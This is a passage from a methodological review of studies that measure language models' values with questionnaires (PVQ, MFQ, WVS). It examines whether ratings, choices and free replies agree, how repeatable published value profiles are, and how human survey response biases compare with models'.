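Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026), in *STONIC*, used all three formats on the same 5,144 situations. They tested 35 configurations of open-weight models, 20 with chat training and 15 without. Each situation came with two or five ready-made responses. The models rated each response separately, using the PVQ's six answer phrases, and chose between pairs of responses, shown in both orders. They also wrote their own reply without seeing the ready-made responses, then chose between that reply and the ready-made ones.

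A program scored the texts for Schwartz's ten values, so each model had one ranking of the values per format. The table shows how well these rankings agreed in the 17 configurations with complete data.

| Formats compared | Median rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Rating and choice | 0.73 |
| Choice and free reply | 0.50 |
| Rating and free reply | 0.43 |

Benevolence was one of the top two values in the ratings and the free replies. In the choices, self-direction and conformity came first.

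The models also answered the PVQ-40, and the resulting ranking of values was almost uncorrelated with the one from their free replies (correlation .037, n = 14, presumably 14 configurations). This evidence is limited because the PVQ portraits do not correspond to the situations, so the subject matter changed along with the format. Each configuration also answered each portrait only once. With only ten values to rank, two unrelated rankings from a single model would correlate anywhere between about −0.65 and +0.65 in 95% of cases.

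The 0.73 for rating and choice profiles may be too high, because both come from the same ready-made texts. In a simpler test that needs no value labels, Chetvergov and colleagues checked whether a model chose the response it had rated higher, counting ties as half. The median configuration did so about 70% of the time, and all 17 did so more often than chance. Ratings therefore predict choices when both concern the same texts. The test provides little evidence about models without chat training, because 14 of the 15 such models gave too few usable answers.

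The three formats can still give very different results in individual cases. In a situation about divorce, GLM-4.7-Flash gave its highest rating to a response about personal growth and a support network. But it chose another response in every paired comparison, and its free-text reply recommended a lawyer and a plan.

Scoring errors explain some of the disagreement with free text. The main scoring program found no value at all in 47% of the replies, while the four alternatives found at least one in 96% or more. Three people who labelled 200 replies agreed only moderately (a kappa of .415, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Errors of this kind lower a correlation in a predictable way:

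observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √(reliability of format 1 × reliability of format 2)

If ratings had a reliability of 0.9 and free text only 0.5, their scores would correlate at 0.67 even if both measured exactly the same values. Chetvergov and colleagues treat the text comparisons as exploratory because no configuration had enough scorable text in all four of their sets of situations.

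The models also usually chose their own replies over the ready-made ones. On a scale from −1 (the model's own reply always loses) to +1 (it always wins, in both orders), the median was 0.79. The models' replies may have won because they were more detailed. But the result also suggests that a forced choice often leaves out the answer the model would have given, so it shows which of the available options the model ranks highest.

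### How Value Portrait chose its items

One of the four collections is *Value Portrait*, which Han, Choi and colleagues built because they distrusted the labels in older collections. Annotators had labelled each text in those collections with the values it seemed to express. When Han and colleagues asked people how similar sampled texts were to their own thoughts, the answers matched the labels for only 5% of the texts in one collection and 10% in another.

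They therefore chose items based on the values of the people who agreed with them. They took 104 real queries from chatbot conversations, Reddit and the advice column Dear Abby, and had GPT-4o write five replies to each. They then asked 681 people to fill in the PVQ-21 and rate how similar the replies were to their own thoughts, with about 46 people rating each reply. A reply became a benevolence item if its ratings correlated at 0.3 or more with the raters' own benevolence scores.

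This procedure lets in a lot of noise. It checks 5,200 correlations, one for each pairing of 520 replies with ten values. With 46 people, about 4% of these would be stronger than 0.3 in either direction by chance, giving around 220 false links. Han and colleagues found 549 links, so as many as two in five may be accidental. The rest seem to carry information, because in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Song, Choi and colleagues estimated the links from four-fifths of the raters and could predict which replies the remaining fifth would identify with.

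Han and colleagues gave the items to 44 models and asked for ratings on the PVQ's scale. The content is more realistic than the PVQ's, but the format is still a self-rating, and the results resemble earlier ones. Models scored high on benevolence, security and self-direction, and low on power, achievement and tradition.

### Questionnaire scores and everyday replies

Song and colleagues kept the Value Portrait replies but dropped the ratings. For eight open models with 4 to 235 billion parameters, they calculated how likely each model was to write each reply to a query. A value's score was the average log-probability of the replies linked to it:

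score(value) = average over queries of [average of log P(reply | query) over the linked replies]

A model scores high on benevolence if it assigns relatively high probability to replies that benevolent people agree with. Song and colleagues compared the resulting ranking of values with the rankings from the PVQ-40 and the PVQ-21.

The two questionnaires agreed well, with an average rank correlation of 0.74. The PVQ-40 and the everyday replies correlated at only 0.31, ranging from −0.08 for Qwen3-30B to 0.72 for Qwen2.5-72B. In all eight models, power ranked higher in the replies than on the PVQ-40, and hedonism ranked lower.

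The probability of a reply depends on much besides values, such as its length and phrasing. If every token has a probability of 0.5, a reply of 100 tokens is about a million times as likely as one of 120. Song and colleagues repeated the analysis with the average per token, and the questionnaires still agreed with each other significantly better than with the replies. But averaging does not remove the effect of phrasing. GPT-4o wrote all the replies, and a model may assign some of them a low probability because of how they are worded.

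Items for the same value also no longer got similar scores in the everyday replies. On the PVQ-40, the value an item measures explained 53% of the variation in a model's item scores, compared with 23% expected by chance. For the everyday replies, it explained about 4%, the chance level. In people's ratings of the same replies, it explained 8.4%, compared with 2.3% expected by chance. But people gave ratings, while the models' scores were probabilities, so this comparison changes the format as well as the respondent.

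### Do models recognise what an item measures?

Song and colleagues suspect that models can tell which values the PVQ's items measure. They showed seven of the models an item and a definition of a value, and asked whether the item measured that value. They scored the answers with F1, which penalises both misses and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. The average was 0.69 for the PVQ-40, 0.72 for the PVQ-21 and 0.09 for the everyday replies. A model that recognises a benevolence item can give the approved answer to it and to every similar item, regardless of the advice it would give a user.

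The 0.09 may also arise because the links in Value Portrait depend on who agreed with a reply. The text itself may contain few signs of these links, so a human reader might also do badly on the recognition test. When Han and colleagues first tried to have replies written for particular values, only about 11% matched the intended value.

Song and colleagues ran a better test by rewording all 40 PVQ items to make the values less obvious. The share of variation explained by the value fell from 53% to 43%, but the drop appeared in only five of the eight models and was not statistically significant (p = .078). The rewording did not hide the values well, since the models' recognition score fell only from 0.70 to 0.63.

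A comparison of four models before and after chat training is more suggestive. Training raised the explained share from 42% to 61% on the original items but left it at 45% on the reworded ones. Chat training may teach models to answer consistently when they can easily tell which value an item is about, although four pairs of models is a small sample.

The same gap appeared when Song and colleagues assigned the models roles, such as an elderly or a right-wing person. The models' PVQ-40 scores mostly shifted in the same direction as the differences between real groups in the European Social Survey, with an average cosine similarity of 0.60 (1 means the directions match perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated). The similarity was −0.03 for the everyday replies, so a persona that looks realistic on the PVQ may not give realistic advice.

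### Questionnaire scores and chosen actions

*Knowing But Not Doing*, by Huang, Qin and colleagues, compared 47 Americans with ten models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. All of them completed the PVQ-40 and responded to dilemmas from Reddit by choosing one of four actions, each representing a different value. In one dilemma, a separated father wants to take his three-year-old to his new partner's house without consulting the mother. The mother's options include using her position as a parent to insist on being consulted and proposing a meeting to clarify their agreement.

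PVQ-40 scores and choices correlated at 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for the people. These appear to be correlations between group averages on ten values, so they are too imprecise to show that people are more consistent than models. With ten data points, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.41 runs from about −0.3 to 0.8. Group averages also can't show whether the individuals who rate benevolence highest choose benevolent actions most often.

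The choices hardly distinguished the models from one another. Their choice profiles correlated at 0.99 or more with each other and at 0.99 with the average human profile. This may be due to the actions themselves, since almost everyone will avoid the action written for power if it is usually bad advice, whatever their values. Individual people varied far more, but each answered only about 107 dilemmas, while most of the models answered 15,000 questions under five prompts.

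Rewording the prompt changed PVQ-40 scores by 9.3% on average and choice scores by 2.5%. The smaller change in choice scores may reflect the number of questions, because an average over thousands of questions will be steadier than an average over 40 items, even if the individual answers are equally unstable.

*Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* instead matches actions to individual WVS questions. Each scenario has two actions, one for each of two opposing answers, and the models rated how much they favoured each. In most cases, these ratings correlated at only 0.1 to 0.3 with the probabilities the models gave to the corresponding WVS answers. The highest correlations, around 0.4, came from the written answers of Qwen2.5 7B and 14B. Some weaker models showed no correlation or a negative one. However, GPT-4-turbo wrote the actions and was told to make them all appropriate and ethical,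 so a model might reasonably rate both highly, which would leave little difference for its stated values to predict.

The choice of statistic can make the gap between stated values and chosen actions look larger. Hua Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, asked seven models whether they agreed with each of 56 values in 132 contexts, such as health in Nigeria. The models then chose between an action that expressed the value and one that went against it. F1 scores for agreement between the two tasks ran from 0.18 for GPT-3.5-turbo to 0.56 for GPT-4o-mini. Because the coding treats "disagree" as the positive class, F1 leaves out cases where a model agreed with a value and chose the action that expressed it. GPT-4o-mini agreed with most values, and its statement and action conflicted in only 1,144 of 7,392 cases. That is an 85% match rate, though the reported figures imply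 that about 71% would have matched by chance.

Allowing neutral answers can change the result even more. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) had 24 models choose between pairs of abstract values, such as truthfulness and privacy, and then between actions in 3,000 dilemmas. When Llama-3.1-405B had to pick a side, its rankings of 16 values from the two tasks correlated at about 0.2. When it could answer "depends" or "equal preference" to the abstract questions, the correlation rose to about 0.7. When models could also give neutral answers to the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them.

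This happens because Mahajan and colleagues leave neutral answers out of the rankings. For the abstract questions, that removes comparisons in which the model had only a weak preference. In the dilemmas, many models answered neutrally so often that too few choices remained for a reliable ranking.

### Do the formats have to agree?

One defense of questionnaires is that the formats measure different things. Someone may value excitement in their own life and still advise a stranger not to quit a steady job. A rating shows what a respondent endorses, a forced choice shows which value they put first when values conflict, and a free-text reply to a user also depends on what the user needs. People's answers also differ between formats for other reasons. In pilot work for *LKValues* (2026), many Sri Lankan respondents called "political freedom" unimportant when asked directly but supported it more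 strongly in a concrete situation, perhaps because the term was unfamiliar.

This reply is plausible only if each format gives similar results when researchers repeat it with other items and wordings. Otherwise, noise could explain the disagreement. The evidence is mixed. The PVQ-40 and the PVQ-21 agree with each other, but they are versions of the same questionnaire. In the models Song and colleagues tested, everyday replies linked to the same value show no consistency with one another. In most of these studies, the subject matter changed along with the format. Comparing a model's PVQ scores with its ratings of the *STONIC* responses would help separate the effects of subject matter and format, because both use the same six answer phrases.

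In *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, Hung (2026) presented eight models with the same 15 outcomes in five formats. Five models gave enough usable answers for the main analysis. Hung split the differences between the models' preferences into a part that was the same in every format (a variance of 0.028) and a part that changed with the format (0.196). The part that changed made up 87.6% of the total, compared with an average of 28% in simulated data with no format effect. The outcomes concern AI welfare, such as shutdown and loss of memory, so the results may not carry over to the values that questionnaires measure.

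Two similar formats, choosing between two outcomes and predicting that choice, gave almost the same ranking, with a correlation of .99. But the forced choices correlated at −.29 with a task in which models could collect points by accepting a penalty described in words. Agreement between two closely related formats, such as two versions of the PVQ, is therefore weak evidence that a third format would give the same result.

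If, as the defender replies, a PVQ score measures only what a model endorses when asked about itself, a high benevolence score is no evidence that the model will give benevolent advice. Researchers who want a self-report to predict behaviour can ask for the prediction directly. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) does this by describing a situation and asking, "Out of 100 situations like this, in how many would you" take a certain action? If a model answers 90 but takes the action 40 times, the self-report is wrong, because both numbers measure how often the model takes that action.

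## Can a published value profile be reproduced?

Even if a questionnaire score doesn't predict behaviour, another team should get the same score when it repeats the measurement. The team can send the same prompt to the same model again to see how much the answers vary by chance. It can reword the prompt to see whether the profile depends on the original wording, or send the original prompt to a newer version of the model to see whether the developer's changes altered the profile. In practice, most teams change the model, the prompt and the questionnaire all at once, so if their results differ from the published ones, nobody can tell which change was responsible.

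### Running the same prompt again

Models usually repeat their answers when the prompt and settings stay the same. Didenko and colleagues ran each scenario 30 or 50 times on each of their 20 models at temperature 0. The median model made the same choice in about 99.5% of runs, and the least consistent one, Sonar Pro, did so in 91.7%. Nguyen and Ahmad left GPT-4o-mini at its default temperature, and it still gave the same answer in all ten runs on eight of their ten questions.

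Temperature 0 doesn't guarantee identical answers. Didenko and colleagues cite a test by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, in which a large open model wrote 80 different texts in 1,000 runs of one prompt at temperature 0. Servers process requests in batches, and the batch size slightly changes the rounding in the calculations. This can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks. When the lab removed the effect of batch size, all 1,000 texts were the same.

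*Calibrated to Whom?* (Asseri and Asseri, 2026) reports even higher repeatability for JEV, a model that returns a probability for each answer option instead of writing text. JEV answered a 24-item questionnaire on national culture as 12 Saudi personas, as 12 American personas and without a persona. The intraclass correlation was 0.997, where 1 means that repeated measurements agree perfectly. This measure compares the variation between repetitions with the total variation, so such a high figure is easier to reach when the answers differ widely from one another.

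They also worded the request in eight ways. The difference between the Saudi and American personas had the same direction with all eight wordings, though its size may have varied.

### Three profiles based on Schwartz's values

*Assessing the Alignment of Large Language Models With Human Values* (Hadar-Shoval, Asraf and colleagues, 2024) measured the values of four chatbots that people might use for mental health advice. *Cultural Value Alignment in Large Language Models* (Segerer, 2025) compared the values of the Chinese model DeepSeek with those of two American models. *Do AI Models Have Values?* (Zhang and Han, 2026) tested the most models. The details of this last study in the table come from a summary by Didenko and colleagues, and a dash marks what the summary leaves out.

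| | Hadar-Shoval and colleagues | Segerer | Zhang and Han |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Bard, Claude 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, all in August 2023 | Gemini 2.0, ChatGPT 4o, DeepSeek R1 | 30 models from 10 developers |
| Questionnaire | PVQ-RR, 57 items | PVQ, 40 items | Schwartz Value Survey, 57 items |
| Instructions | Rate how well each statement fits the personality your creators wanted you to have | Rate how much each person is like you | Answer with a number only |
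| Runs | 10 per model | Not stated | Repeated, with over 50,000 observations in total |
| Centring | Yes | No | – |
| Highest | Compared with people: universalism in all four models, self-direction in three | Universalism and benevolence, scored together | – |
| Lowest | Compared with people: power, achievement and face (protecting one's public image) | Power and achievement, scored together, but clearly only in DeepSeek | – |

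The Schwartz Value Survey, which is older than the PVQ, names values such as "social power" and asks respondents how important each is as a guiding principle in their lives. The questionnaire alone could therefore explain a difference between Zhang and Han's results and the other two profiles. Zhang and Han have about 24 runs per model and language, if each observation is one rating and the six models that also answered in Chinese count twice.

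The "highest" and "lowest" rows mean different things in the two PVQ studies. Hadar-Shoval and colleagues compare each score with the median of 49 cultural groups, while Segerer compares the models' ratings of different values with one another. Suppose the median centred score for benevolence is 0.9 among the cultural groups, and a model scores 0.7, its highest score for any value. Benevolence would count as high in Segerer's comparison and low in Hadar-Shoval and colleagues'.

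### How repeatable are these profiles?

The good reliability that Hadar-Shoval and colleagues report is weak evidence that the profiles would repeat. They split each model's runs into halves and found an intraclass correlation of 0.851 between them. By their description, they calculated this from the mean rating over all 57 items, which centring removes. The correlation therefore shows that the models' general level of rating was fairly stable, but not that the values kept their order. Even that level varied, as most differences between the halves fell between −0.84 and +1.00 points on the six-point scale.

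They also report Cronbach's alphas of .74 to .97 for the ten values, based on all 40 runs pooled. But the ten runs of each model are not independent respondents, so the effective sample size is closer to 4 than to 40.

The main chart shows *t* values, which divide a model's difference from people by the noise in its runs. If a model differs from people by 0.1 points and its ten runs have a standard deviation of 0.05, *t* is 0.1 / (0.05 / √10) = 6.3. For another model with ten runs, a difference of 0.8 points and a standard deviation of 0.8, *t* is only 3.2. The first model would have the deeper colour on the chart, although its scores are much closer to people's. A team repeating the study should therefore compare its results with the mean scores rather than the chart.

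Hadar-Shoval and colleagues tested their prompt by slightly rewording it and running each model ten more times. They report high consistency between the two versions. However, both versions ask about the personality the creators intended, so the test does not show how the models would score under the PVQ's own instructions. The researchers also say they did not assess sensitivity to prompt variation.

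Segerer used the instructions from the paper questionnaire, including the request to tick a box. Segerer does not report the temperature, the number of runs, or whether the 40 items were presented in one conversation. ChatGPT gave the highest ratings in all four groups of values. Centring the scores would have reduced the effect of this general tendency to give high ratings.

The finding about DeepSeek is imprecise because the PVQ-40 has only seven items on power and achievement. In Segerer's statistical model, DeepSeek's odds of giving these items a higher rating were lower than expected from the other results. The 95% interval for this reduction runs from 9% to more than 99%.

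DeepSeek's written reasons suggest another explanation for its low ratings. When asked about someone who wants to impress others, it replied that as an AI it had no personal goals or ambitions. Gemini also said it had no personal desire to impress, but it counted being useful as a form of success and chose "a little like me". The two models may differ less in their values than in how they apply a question about people to themselves. A prompt that told them how to apply such questions could make the difference disappear.

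### Which findings recur?

The most consistent finding is that models rate concern for others highly. It appears in both PVQ studies in the table, and *Research: Do LLMs Have Values?* (Loewen-Colón, Heblich and Birkenbach, 2025) reports the same for ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Gemini on the PVQ-RR. Rozen and colleagues found benevolence near the top and power at the bottom for many combinations of model and prompt.

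This order is also common among people, so it does little to distinguish models from people or from each other. Value Compass, a project that evaluates models' values, reports that most models rank Schwartz's values much as people across cultures do. Hadar-Shoval and colleagues make the more informative claim that models rate universalism higher than people do, but Segerer's study has no human comparison group, so it cannot confirm this.

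Findings about other values are less consistent. The four chatbots of 2023 differed on benevolence and conformity, and Loewen-Colón and colleagues found differences between models on benevolence, self-direction and following rules. Three of the four chatbots scored above people on self-direction, and three scored below people on at least one kind of security. Self-direction belongs to the group of values called openness to change, and security to the group called conservation. Segerer found almost no difference between these two groups. The results don't strictly contradict each other, because only the study of the four chatbots compares models with people.

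Published MFQ profiles are harder to compare because studies number the answers differently. On a scale from 0 to 5, the 15 models that Costa and colleagues tested without a persona average 4.11 for care and 1.95 for purity, a gap of 2.16. Converted to the same scale, the gap is 1.27 for politically moderate Americans and 1.12 for Andersen and Dichas's Norwegian sample. The models rate care further above purity than either human group does, and a bias that raises all ratings equally could not explain the difference. But the size of the gap may depend on the prompt. In Andersen and Dichas's study, two models' profiles moved much closer to the Norwegian average when the scale was reversed.

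A newer version of the questionnaire, the MFQ-2, makes comparison even harder. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) gives it to ten American and ten Chinese models and concludes that American values persist in the Chinese models. The study asks the questions in English and Chinese, and tells the models that they are Chinese citizens, American citizens or neither, to check whether results depend on language or role. But the MFQ-2 splits fairness into two scales, so these results cannot confirm a fairness score from the original MFQ.

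### Repeating a cultural map

A closer attempt at replication concerns the Inglehart–Welzel map. Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2024) placed five OpenAI models on this map in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*. They asked ten IVS questions under ten descriptions of the respondent, such as "an average human being", at temperature 0 and without repeats. Nguyen and Ahmad give the models' average position as 3.35 on the self-expression axis and 0.50 on the secular-rational axis.

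In 2026, they repeated the procedure with the same questions and a neutral prompt modelled on the original. The table shows some of their results. The last column is the straight-line distance from the 2024 average.

| | Self-expression | Secular-rational | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.66 | 0.18 | 0.45 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.05 | −1.72 | 3.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.28 | 0.39 | 2.07 |
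| Yi-6B | 3.28 | 0.53 | 0.08 |
| Average of all ten models with a position | 2.97 | 0.59 | 0.39 |

The broad finding held up, because all ten models fell in the self-expression half of the map. GPT-4o also came close to the earlier average, but GPT-4o-mini did not. Chance is unlikely to explain this, since GPT-4o-mini was one of the two steadiest models in the study. The two GPT models average (4.86, −0.77), about 2.0 units from the average for 2024. "GPT models" is therefore too broad a category to be given a single position.

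Yi-6B, a Chinese model with 6 billion parameters, was closest to the OpenAI average, at a distance of 0.08 units. But it was also the noisiest model in the study. On nine of the ten questions, its answers varied more than the models' average answers differed from one another. A small distance on the map is therefore weak evidence that two models have similar values. A familiar position for the average of all ten models is also weak evidence that their values are similar, because models far apart on the map can average out to that position.

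It is also unclear whether GPT-4o matched the average GPT position or its own earlier one. Nguyen and Ahmad mostly describe (3.35, 0.50) as the average GPT position, but once call it the reference for GPT-4o. If (3.35, 0.50) was GPT-4o's own position in 2024, the 0.45 would measure how far that model's result moved between the two studies.

The two maps may not match exactly either. The coordinates come from these formulas:

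x = 1.81 × PC1 + 0.38

y = 1.61 × PC2 − 0.01

PC1 and PC2 are the two main dimensions along which survey answers vary. According to the summary by Didenko and colleagues, Tao and colleagues derived them from 393,536 individual responses and placed 107 countries on the map. Nguyen and Ahmad say they used average answers from 88 countries, leaving out countries with missing data. Different data produce slightly different dimensions, so a model could give the same ten answers in both studies and still get different coordinates. Comparing the ten answers directly would avoid this problem.

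### Does the order of the models hold?

A profile may be useful even if its scores shift, as long as the models stay in the same order. Didenko and colleagues examined fourteen earlier instruments for measuring models' values or culture and found that only three came with repeatability statistics. One is Nguyen and Ahmad's noise-to-signal ratio. Another comes from David Rozado, who had 24 models take 11 political tests ten times each. The typical variation between retakes was 8% of the average score.

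Grgur Kovač and colleagues gave the 40-item PVQ to 21 models and checked whether each model ranked its values the same way in different contexts. When the models had no assigned persona, ranking stability varied from 0.17 to 0.84 across models.

The count of three depends on what qualifies. Some of the other instruments report related statistics, such as confidence intervals, and the fourteen do not include the study by Hadar-Shoval and colleagues, which reports several measures of reliability. But the gap is real, since several of the studies asked each question only once.

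In their own test of 20 models, Didenko and colleagues varied the topic of the scenarios, the role of the model, the language and the temperature. They ranked the models under each condition and measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical. Its chance level depends on the number of rankings, averaging 0.5 for two and 0.25 for four, so values of W for different factors are hard to compare. The average correlation between two rankings is easier to read:

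average correlation = (mW − 1) / (m − 1)

Here *m* is the number of rankings. For the four roles on the sacred–secular axis, W is 0.51, but the average correlation is only (4 × 0.51 − 1) / 3 = 0.35.

The table gives these correlations for both axes. Each topic and role has its own scenarios, so even models with perfectly stable values would not keep exactly the same order. The figures in brackets are estimates of the highest correlation such models could reach.

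| What changed | Rankings compared | Obedient–emancipative | Sacred–secular |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 2 | 0.97 (1.00) | 0.99 (1.00) |
| Language, English or Russian | 2 | 0.90 (1.00) | 0.79 (1.00) |
| Topic | 7 | 0.59 (0.69) | 0.41 (0.44) |
| Role | 4 | 0.65 (0.80) | 0.35 (0.56) |

The models' ranking changed little when the language or temperature changed, though only eleven models took those tests. It changed more between roles. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was first or second in every role on both axes, but some other models moved a long way. T-lite went from 19th to 4th on the obedient–emancipative axis, and gpt-oss-120b from 4th to 18th on the sacred–secular one. Repeating the test may again place a given model among the most emancipative of the 20, but it probably won't reproduce an exact rank such as eighth.

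The scores changed a lot with the role the model was given. Models chose the emancipative or secular option 57% of the time when acting on a user's behalf and 80% of the time when judging someone else's behaviour. This 22-percentage-point gap is more than three-quarters as large as the gap between the lowest- and highest-scoring models (55% and 84%). Two teams that chose different roles could therefore publish very different scores for the same model without either making a mistake.

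Didenko and colleagues used one prompt template and kept the options in a fixed order, so their results don't show what happens when the formatting changes.

### When the model changes or disappears

The evidence on new model versions is weaker. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of the field, cites three studies from 2023 and 2024 in concluding that value orientations change across model versions and families. *AI Worldviews*, a second-hand summary of a test by *The Economist*, reports that 25 models answered the WVS and that DeepSeek R1 and DeepSeek V4 Flash ended up far apart. How similar two models look can apparently also depend on the questionnaire. *AI Worldviews* describes GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 as near-twins, but in Segerer's PVQ study ChatGPT 4o gave the highest ratings and DeepSeek R1 mostly the lowest.

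A fair test of a new version would send both versions the same prompts at about the same time, but both are often available for only a short period. Bard and Claude 2 are no longer available, so nobody can check whether the 2023 profiles described them correctly. If Bard's successor, Gemini, scored lower on universalism on the same questionnaire, the cause could be Google's training or an error in the original measurement, and no new data could show which.

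Models can also change without getting a new name. Nguyen and Ahmad warn that providers can silently update the models behind their APIs, so they report their data collection dates. They also compared their first results from the commercial models with later ones and saw no drift. Any team that collects data over several weeks can easily do the same check. With open models, researchers can avoid the problem by keeping the exact files they used.

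Models with different names can also give identical answers. In the test of 20 models, Didenko and colleagues found that Alice AI LLM and YandexGPT did so on all 214 scenarios for which both had usable results. They conclude that the panel effectively contained 19 models. A reader who saw only the names might have thought the two results independently confirmed each other.

Printing the full prompt makes a value profile easier to reproduce. If a paper names the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ) but does not print its prompt, a second team has to guess the system prompt, the wording of the items and the number of items per conversation. If that team gets different results, a wrong guess may be the reason.

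### What should a paper report?

Each of these cases points to something that a second team would need to know.

| What to report | Why |
|---|---|
| Exact model version, dates, and whether the team used a website or a programming interface | Providers update and retire models, and two names can cover one model |
| The full prompt, with the system prompt and the number of items per conversation | "The PVQ" can mean a question about the model itself or about its creators' intentions |
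| Temperature, number of runs and spread of the answers | A single run cannot show how much the answers vary |
| Numbering of the scale, centring and comparison group | The same score can be high within a model and low compared with people |
| Every raw answer, including refusals | Others can then redo the scoring after the model has gone |
| Results under at least one other prompt | A repeatable answer may still depend on one wording |

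The last requirement matters even for recent commercial models. When Nguyen and Ahmad asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 how justifiable homosexuality is, 25 of 29 alternative prompts produced a different answer than the first prompt did. A team that used only the first prompt could have repeated it many times, found the answer stable, and published a number that few of the other wordings reproduced.

Nguyen and Ahmad recommend that researchers choose the system prompt in advance, report at least one alternative, and show the uncertainty around each position on the map. They also suggest leaving out any question on which a model's noise exceeds the differences between models. This is hard to combine with the map, which requires answers to all ten questions, because it would remove six questions for GPT-4o and leave a different set for each model.

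Published materials often include only part of what a second team needs. Didenko and colleagues released their scenarios in both languages but deliberately left out the models' responses, so another team can rerun the test but cannot check the original scores. Segerer linked to the original answers but did not state the number of runs or the temperature. A reader could still use those answers to centre the ratings and see how much of the difference between ChatGPT and DeepSeek remains.

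## Do people's survey answers shift in the same way?

Survey researchers knew decades before language models existed that the form of a question changes people's answers. A model trained on human text may have learned the same patterns, so the shifts in its answers could be a realistic imitation of people's. If its answers shift for other reasons, the methods researchers use to correct surveys of people may not work on models.

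### Four effects in people

Survey researchers usually measure such an effect with a split-ballot experiment. They divide respondents into two groups at random, give each group a different version of the question, and compare the results.

In the best-known example, from 1941, Rugg asked some Americans whether the United States should "allow" public speeches against democracy, and others whether it should "forbid" them. According to CBS News, 75% would not allow the speeches but only 54% would forbid them, although the two answers are equivalent. Rugg's explanation, quoted in Macmillan's *It Depends How You Ask*, was that "forbid" makes the threat to civil liberties more apparent.

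*The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses* (Kalton and Schuman, 1982) reviews the evidence on three other effects, one of which is acquiescence, the tendency to agree. Schuman and Presser gave some respondents the statement that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime, and gave others the opposite statement. In the first group, 59.6% agreed. Without acquiescence, about the same share of the second group should have disagreed, but only 43.2% did. If everyone answered, 56.8% of the second group agreed, so a majority agreed with each of two contradictory statements. Across both versions, 58.2% of the answers were "agree", compared with the 50% expected without acquiescence.

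The order of the options has a weaker effect. On paper questionnaires, people slightly favour the first option. When interviewers read the options aloud, people favoured the last one in some experiments, while order had almost no effect in others. In Kalton's tests of four spoken questions, an option gained about two percentage points when it was read first, which was barely statistically significant.

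Offering a middle option raised the share of neutral answers by 10 to 20 percentage points in one series of experiments and by 15 to 49 points in another. In the first series, the neutral answers came proportionately from both sides, so the balance between supporters and opponents stayed the same. The balance changed in two of the three comparable experiments in the second series.

### Why people's answers move

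One common explanation for order effects is limited effort. A respondent who settles for the first acceptable answer will favour options near the top of a printed list, while someone listening to an interviewer may remember the last option best. *Response Order Effects in Dichotomous Categorical Questions Presented Orally* reports that people chose the last option more often when the question encouraged them to hear all the answers before judging, especially if they had little education.

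Many people also form a judgment on the spot. In two experiments that Kalton and Schuman describe, 30% of respondents gave an opinion on proposed laws that hardly anyone could have heard of. When the question offered "no opinion" as an answer, that share fell to 10% or less. People who invent an opinion during the interview have little to go on except the question, which may be why its form affects them more than it affects people with firm opinions.

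People can also agree out of politeness towards whoever wrote the questionnaire. It is less clear why they answer "forbid" and "allow" questions differently. Holleman (1999), in *The Nature of the Forbid/Allow Asymmetry*, asks whether the verb changes the attitude people arrive at or only how they translate it into a yes or no.

These explanations do not easily apply to a model. A model does not get tired, and the whole list of options is still in its prompt when it answers. Even if its answers shift in the same direction as people's, the cause may be different.

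### Nine models from 2023

Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Exhibit Human-like Response Biases?*, tested whether models react to these changes as people do. They rewrote opinion questions from Pew's American Trends Panel in five ways known to change people's answers. The nine models were three sizes of Llama 2, each with and without chat training, Solar (a version of Llama 2 70B trained to follow instructions) and two versions of GPT-3.5. All are long out of date, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

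Each model answered both versions of every question 50 times at a temperature of 1. For each type of change, Tjuatja and colleagues averaged the shift over all the questions and tested whether the average differed from zero. The table shows how many models shifted significantly in the same direction as people, how many shifted significantly in the opposite direction, and how many did not shift significantly. The effects appear to be in percentage points, because some are larger than 50.

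| Change | What people tend to do | Same | Opposite | No clear shift | Range of effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Wouldn't you agree…" added | Agree more | 6 | 1 | 2 | −11.9 to +18.5 |
| "Allow" becomes "forbid" | Avoid forbidding | 1 | 3 | 5 | −60.4 to +25.3 |
| Options reversed | Favour the first | 4 | 3 | 2 | −11.1 to +45.8 |
| Middle option removed | Choose moderate answers | 6 | 1 | 2 | −3.5 to +26.5 |
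| "Don't know" added | Use the middle option less | 5 | 1 | 3 | −11.9 to +4.3 |

Of the 45 results, 22 shift in the same direction as people's answers, 9 shift in the opposite direction and 14 show no clear shift. No model matched people on all five changes. One of the 22 is uncertain because Solar's order effect is +9.7 in the published paper but −9.7 in an earlier version.

Some of these tests are weak evidence of the effect they are named after. The forbid/allow score is the share of "no" answers to the "allow" version minus the share of "yes" answers to the "forbid" version. Rugg's respondents would score 75 − 54 = +21. A model that always chooses A, which stands for "yes" in both versions, would score 0 − 100 = −100. The three Llama 2 models without chat training scored between −42 and −60. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that models of this kind often favour the letter A, so these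 scores may reflect the letter rather than the verb. The two versions also differ in more than the verb. In the printed example, one version asks whether voting is a privilege that can be limited, and the other asks whether it is a fundamental right.

The acquiescence test has a similar problem. Braun objects that "wouldn't you agree" is a leading phrase that influences people too, so the test does not isolate a general tendency to agree.

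The formula for option order seems to contain an error. As printed, it takes how often a model chooses the original last option after the list is reversed and subtracts how often it chooses the original first option before the reversal. A model that always chose the first option listed would score 100 − 100 = 0, despite having the strongest possible order bias. The formula would work if both terms counted the original last option, so this may be only a misprint. Until someone checks the code, the order results are less certain than the others.

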